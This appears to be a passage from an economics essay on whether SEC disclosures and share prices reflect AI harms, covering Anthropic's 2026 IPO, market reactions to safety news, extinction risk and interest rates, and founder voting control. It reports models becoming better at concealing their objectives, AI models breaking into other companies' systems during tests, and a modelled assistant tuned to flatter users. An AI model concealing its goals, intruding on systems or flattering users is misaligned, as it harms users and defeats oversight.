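Disclosure has improved for many harms. The share of all incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For incidents that demeaned a group of people, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% afterwards, but for social system harms it was still 96%.

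#### Financial and impact materiality

The gap follows from the legal test for disclosure, under which a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep a share. Under this standard, known as financial materiality, a company has to disclose a harm to other people only if the harm might lose it money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. Impact materiality would also require it to disclose serious harm that will never cost it anything. European rules on sustainability reporting combine the two, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

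Defenders of financial materiality usually argue that serious harms eventually become expensive for the company. That can happen when someone has a claim against the company, as a driver does after a crash, but readers of a newspaper that has lost its traffic have no such claim. Allmendinger and his colleagues observed only what companies disclosed, so they can't tell whether the harms missing from those disclosures cost the companies nothing or the companies left out the costs.

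A harm can also be too small for a very large company to mention. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. A $100 million loss would be a disaster for most businesses but is only 0.01% of a $1 trillion company's value.

#### What a filing leaves out

A matching warning may still contain very little information. Almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A company that says its AI "may produce inaccurate results" has disclosed a type of risk without telling investors how often errors happen, how many people they affect or what they might cost. Lee notes in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that lawyers draft these passages defensively and often compare them with those of similar companies. When every company includes the same warning, investors can no longer use it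 to tell a careful company from a careless one. Cybersecurity warnings similarly became a poorer guide to later breaches after the SEC encouraged every company to include them.

Companies also seldom tell investors in their filings that a harm has already occurred. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. Where a warning was already in place, they left it unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only vague changes after another 44%. Cohen and his co-authors found that changes in the wording of filings predicted later returns, but investors can't use that signal if the wording stays the same. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they already use to announce important events between regular reports.

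Companies' disclosures about AI have some value to investors. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes research in which companies that disclosed AI activities later grew faster and had more volatile share prices, and option prices also implied more volatility. But volatility includes large gains as well as large losses, so it can't be used to tell who might be harmed.

Gradual harm to users is among the hardest risks to find in company filings. Tesla regularly warns that drivers may rely too much on its driver-assistance features, which have been involved in crashes and lawsuits. Alphabet, Meta and Snap have disclosed little about similar risks from their chatbots. The study covers only companies registered with the SEC, so it omits some of the most important developers. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic published its prospectus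 only after the study's data ended.

More detailed disclosure might change what companies do as well as what investors know. Allmendinger and his colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after the law required operators to include their safety records in financial filings. Mine operators can count injuries, but an AI developer would first have to run a long comparison to find out whether its assistant was making people's lives worse, and a duty to disclose known risks gives it little reason to start one.

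## Whether investors discount the companies that build AI

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of its 335 pages describe risks. Companies about to sell shares always list many risks, but Anthropic was unusually frank about the dangers of its product. Its prospectus mentions the end of humanity, which hardly any others do.

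In its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It conceded that its safeguards were incomplete. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also admitted that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. The company further acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

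### What buyers said and paid

Some weeks before the prospectus came out, several Anthropic employees publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reports what investors and analysts said when journalists asked whether this bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue, and that a company promoting its shares wants this kind of attention. If AI is that powerful, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves, so the danger is a reason to expect higher sales.

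Others were more worried. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that cost the security company CrowdStrike a good part of its market value. All of these views concern investors' money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also suggested that investors might discount the shares, but the reason was Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the benefit of humanity, so the discount would have penalised the company for being too careful.

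*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, the first day of trading, and closed at $97.17, according to *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026).

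The risks clearly didn't deter buyers, but they may have lowered the price buyers were willing to pay. Nobody knows what they would have paid for an identical company with a harmless product. Suppose they saw a 5% chance of an accident that would ruin Anthropic and leave everyone else unharmed. A fair price would then be 5%, or about $4 a share, lower. On the first day, the price moved between about $97 and $115. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord’s $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that three brokers set price targets between $120 and $150 a few days later. A $4 discount could easily go unnoticed among differences this large.

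### Two pieces of safety news in a week

Changes in the price are easier to interpret than its level, and two events soon tested how Anthropic's shares would react to news about safety. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security.

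| Day | News | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First day of trading | +17.1% from the offer price | −2.3% |
| 24 November | Report of staff fears | −6.5% | −1.5% |
| 27 November | First session after Thanksgiving | +11.0% | +2.3% |
| 30 November | Training delay | +15.9% | +1.5% |

Anthropic's abnormal return on the day of the first report depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic did 5 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq index, less than one point worse than the chipmaker Nvidia, which fell 5.9%, and about 5 points better than the data-centre company CoreWeave, which fell 11.8%. Investors seemed at first to have punished the danger and rewarded the caution, and the timing supports this, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) shows that the first report was circulating before the market opened.

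There was also plenty of other news. AP's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the US market* (2026) attributes the day's losses to fears of an AI bubble, high interest rates and tighter regulation after the Democrats' election victories, and does not mention the staff. Moadel adds that Jensen Huang had just returned as Nvidia's chief executive, raising the prospect of stronger competition from freely downloadable models, and that Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had sold some of their own shares in the offering. The size of the loss also depends on the hour at which it is measured. Anthropic was down 11% in mid-morning, according to Choe's *Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks get back to tumbling* (2026), but closed down 6.5%.

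If the report did lower the price, investors may have been reacting to the revenue Anthropic would lose rather than to the danger. A model that is too risky to release earns nothing, so the shares should fall even if investors don't care who might get hurt.

The rise on 30 November has at least as many explanations. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, which would be alarming but also a sign of a very capable product. A Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), suggests that the delay increased trust in the company, but also that bargain hunters were buying after the previous week's fall. Alphabet, which had not delayed anything, rose 7.4% the same day.

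The delay itself should have cost shareholders very little. If every dollar of Anthropic's future profit arrived six weeks later than planned, the company would lose

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1.10)^{6/52}} \approx 1.1\%$$

of its value at a 10% discount rate, unless competitors used the time to overtake it. Amodei was also asking for laws that would slow those competitors down. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Investors who shrugged at the delay may have been right about its price, and their calm doesn't show that they would accept an expensive safety measure.

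In any case, a newly listed share has too short a record for a reliable event study. Anthropic had traded for only three days when the first report came out. On the four other days between its first close and the end of November, the shares moved by roughly −8%, −2%, +1% and +11%, which suggests a daily standard deviation of about 8%. On that basis, the t-statistics for the returns relative to the Nasdaq are about −0.6 for the report of staff fears and 1.8 for the delay, and neither reaches 2. By 3 December the shares had touched $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), well above their price before either announcement.

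Older companies have longer price records, but many are so large that even a costly AI failure might not noticeably move their share price. In August 2026 CNN reported that one of Meta's AI models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three. Even if such an intrusion cost Meta $100 million in compensation, legal fees and repairs, the loss would be too small to detect in the share price of a company worth about $1.5 trillion. If Meta's shares have a daily standard deviation of 2%, a loss has to reach about $60 billion, or two standard deviations, to stand out from ordinary daily movements. A noticeable fall would therefore mean that investors saw the intrusion as a sign of something hundreds of times worse. An unchanged price could mean either that investors didn't care or that they had estimated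 the cost sensibly. Alphabet, which owns Google, also earns most of its money from advertising, so its share price is an even less precise measure of what investors think of Gemini's safety.

### When nobody is left to collect

Human extinction would be the largest harm an AI company could cause, yet the risk of it may hardly affect the company's share price. Suppose shares in an AI developer and a bakery chain will each pay 110 next year, and investors demand a 10% return, so each share costs 100. Investors then learn of a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before the payment. The expected payment falls to 99 for both shares, and government bonds and bank accounts would also be worthless if everyone died. Investors who sell the developer's shares have nowhere safer to put the money, so the two shares should still cost the same.

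The investor could spend the money instead of investing it. If enough people did that, all shares and bonds would become cheaper, and those with the most distant payouts would fall the most. If investors demand a return of 8% a year, a company whose payouts grow by 6% a year sells for 50 times next year's payout. If they add half a percentage point for the yearly chance of extinction, the multiple drops to 40, a fall of 20%. A company whose payouts grow by 2% a year would lose only about 8%. AI developers would probably lose more than most companies, but only because their profits are far off. A maker of experimental cancer drugs with equally distant profits would lose as much, though it had done nothing to cause the danger.

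Investors would survive a smaller catastrophe, so they have reason to care how their shares would perform in one. If an AI-assisted pandemic halved the stock market, people would badly want shares that had kept their value. Before the event, investors should therefore demand a higher return from any developer likely to be held responsible. But limited liability caps shareholders' losses, so the developer's share price would still not reflect most of the damage. Some people may also buy AI shares as insurance, which would push the price up. A translator who expects AI to take her job, for example, can buy shares that will rise if it does.

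#### The argument from interest rates

Since extinction would affect the return on everything, some economists have looked for it in interest rates instead of share prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. It starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

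$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta g$$

Here $\rho$ is people's ordinary impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance that a catastrophe kills them, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\theta$ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

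With $\rho$ at 1%, $\theta$ at 1, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 8%, the rate would be 9%. The effect of extinction risk is smaller. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If that risk is spread evenly over 20 years, $\delta$ is between 0.5% and 1.4%, and with growth still at 1.5% the rate is roughly 3.0 to 3.9%.

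Chow and his co-authors also found that real interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when they first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that investors thought AI was unlikely to transform the economy or destroy humanity within the next few decades.

One objection is that investors who foresee extinction can't make much money from it. They can borrow money and spend it, but few lenders will lend them enough to move a world market. They can also bet that bond prices will fall, but that pays off only if other people come to share their fear in time for them to collect. Chow and his co-authors rely on fear spreading this way, so their argument works better for a danger that gradually becomes obvious than for one that arrives as a surprise.

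People may also respond to AI by saving more. Someone who expects to lose their job, or who thinks only owners of capital will earn much in an automated economy, has good reason to save now, and that lowers interest rates. The formula leaves this out. If half the population saves because it fears for its wages and the other half spends because it expects to be rich, interest rates could stay the same.

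Rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. The ten-year US government bond yielded 4.93% on 24 November 2026, according to AP. If investors expected 3% inflation, the real yield was about 1.9%. Inflation had been a worry all autumn, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reported that traders saw a 94% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate in December. Government borrowing could also raise yields, as could borrowing by AI companies to build data centres.

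The argument is still a useful check on the idea that markets have already priced in the risk of human extinction, but it is much less useful for finding a penalty on any particular company. Interest rates would be high whether investors expected abundance or extinction, and careful developers would pay them along with reckless ones.

### A slow proxy failure, with numbers

If an AI assistant gradually worsens its users' judgement, investors survive, unlike in an extinction, and can sell its maker's shares and buy others that will keep their value. The harm should therefore lower the share price like any other expected loss, but the size of the drop is an open question.

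Take a developer worth $1 trillion whose assistant does $500 billion of damage to society through bad decisions about money, health and work. Assume that a fifth of this would fall on the developer if somebody proved it, through damages, fines and lost customers, that the chance of proof is 40%, that the bill comes after 12 years, and that investors discount at 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The expected penalty is

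$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2 \times 500}{(1.10)^{12}} = \frac{40}{3.14} \approx 12.7 \text{ billion dollars}$$

or about 1.3% of the company. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Weaker case | Price falls by | Stronger case | Price falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $500 billion | $250 billion | 0.6% | $1 trillion | 2.5% |
| Share borne by the firm | 20% | 5% | 0.3% | 50% | 3.2% |
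| Chance of proof | 40% | 10% | 0.3% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Delay | 12 years | 25 years | 0.4% | 4 years | 2.7% |
| Discount rate | 10% | 15% | 0.7% | 5% | 2.2% |

Changing any one assumption leaves the fall in price below 4%. But the assumptions multiply, so the price falls by 33% with all five stronger values and by only 0.004% with all five weaker ones. Two sensible investors could therefore disagree by a factor of several thousand even if both calculated correctly.

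The developer also earns money from the harm in the meantime. If its profit is $100 billion a year, and tuning its assistant to flatter people raises that by 1.9% for 12 years, the extra profit is worth about $12.7 billion today, which cancels the expected penalty. With any larger gain, shareholders would profit from the flattery even if they knew all about it.

A short seller wouldn't gain much from a discovery either. If she learned privately that the harm was certain to be proved, the fair discount would rise from $12.7 billion to $31.9 billion, a difference of 1.9% of the company's value. If she shorted $100 million of shares, she could hope to make about $1.9 million, before fees, once other investors believed her. A study that followed thousands of users for several years could cost more than that.

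#### How the penalty could become large

The best argument that markets would discount such a developer is that these starting values are too conservative. Juries have already accepted that a product's design can injure its users, and Meta's stock fell about 8% relative to the market in two days when they did. Lawyers who win one such case look for others, and an AI assistant with hundreds of millions of users has many potential plaintiffs.

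Large customers can test an assistant on their own staff, so they could act long before any court. The developer would then bear the full loss in years two to five, which analysts' forecasts still cover. One company's results can also spread quickly to the rest of the market, because consultants sell them and competitors quote them. Once customers have run the experiment, a short seller no longer has to pay for it.

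Regulation would make hidden harms even easier to discover. Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and evaluators inside AI companies with employee-level access. These evaluators could ask for the long comparison that an outsider can't run. Investors evidently think about regulation, since AP listed it among the reasons AI shares were falling in November.

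Suppose all this raises the share borne by the developer to 50% and the chance of proof to 70%, and moves the payment up to year five. The expected penalty becomes $109 billion, or 11% of the company's value. To offset this, flattery would have to add about 29% to profits in each of the five years, so managers would have a strong reason to find out how their assistant was affecting people.

#### How it could stay close to zero

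Each of these mechanisms works only if somebody notices the harm. A bank will test whether an AI assistant makes mistakes in loan applications, but it has little reason to test whether the assistant makes loan officers worse parents or slightly more sure of themselves. If the officers' judgement declines over ten years, the bank will probably have changed its software and half its staff by then, so it can't make the comparison that would show whether the assistant caused the decline.

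Harm is also harder to prove here than in the cases that juries have decided. A plaintiff has to show that with a different assistant she would have kept her savings or her marriage, even though the assistant may only have agreed with what she already wanted to do. Regulators could order the long study, but the evaluators Amodei has in mind would mostly look for models that help build weapons or escape control, so they could easily fail to check for a decline in users' judgement.

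Under these conditions, the developer might bear 5% of the harm, with a 10% chance that the harm is proven after 25 years. The expected penalty is about $230 million, or 0.02% of the developer's value, and the added revenue from flattery would cover it almost immediately.

The first set of assumptions seems closer to the truth for an assistant that writes software or checks contracts, because errors show up in the work and the paying customer can leave. The second set is more plausible for a companion or adviser used at home. Independent long-term studies would do the most to change this, since they raise the chance of proving harm, shorten the delay and give customers a reason to leave. Until someone runs them, investors have no particular reason to move from the second estimate to the first, and the developer has a financial reason not to investigate.

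### Shareholders without the votes

At an ordinary company, shareholders who worry about a harm can elect different directors or vote for a change of policy instead of relying on the share price. But at several companies that build AI, they can't win such a vote.

Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) listed founder control among the unknowns that could change its rating of the company's governance. The prospectus resolved that unknown. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders could therefore reject a proposal for an independent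 study of Claude's effects on its users even if every other shareholder voted for it.

Meta and Alphabet reach a similar result by giving their founders' shares ten votes each. If the founders own a fraction $f$ of the company, their share of the votes is

$$\frac{10f}{10f + (1 - f)}$$

which passes one half as soon as $f$ exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, which gives him about 60% of the votes.

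Outside shareholders may have good reasons to want more caution than the founders do. Consider an index fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including 1% of a developer worth $1 trillion. Suppose the other companies are worth $60 trillion, and a safety measure would cost the developer $50 billion but reduce by one percentage point the chance of an AI accident that would destroy a fifth of their value. On average the measure saves the other companies

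$$0.01 \times 0.2 \times 60 \text{ trillion} = 120 \text{ billion dollars}$$

so the fund comes out $0.7 billion ahead, even though its shares in the developer lose $0.5 billion. It should vote for the measure. Founders with most of their wealth in the developer would lose money, and they have the votes to stop it.

The same arrangement can also make it easier for a company to be cautious. Amodei didn't need to persuade shareholders before delaying Anthropic's next model, and trustees who hold no shares have less reason to worry about next quarter's share price. Whether users benefit depends on how well the founders and trustees judge, and on whether anyone tells them about a harm that appears slowly.

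Investors' remaining option is to sell their shares, but this puts little pressure on a company at the discounts calculated above. A company worth $1.5 trillion that raises $80 billion gives up a 5.33% stake. If its shares were 1.3% cheaper, it would give up 5.40%, a difference that would matter little to a company that needs money.

American law also lets shareholders sue a company that misled them about its risks, but after 93 pages of warnings, few of Anthropic's shareholders will be able to claim they weren't told. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law gives them another right. Shareholders in a listed company of this type who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue the directors for failing to weigh the public benefit against profit. Someone harmed by Claude can sue over the injury, but can't bring this kind of suit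 without owning enough shares.
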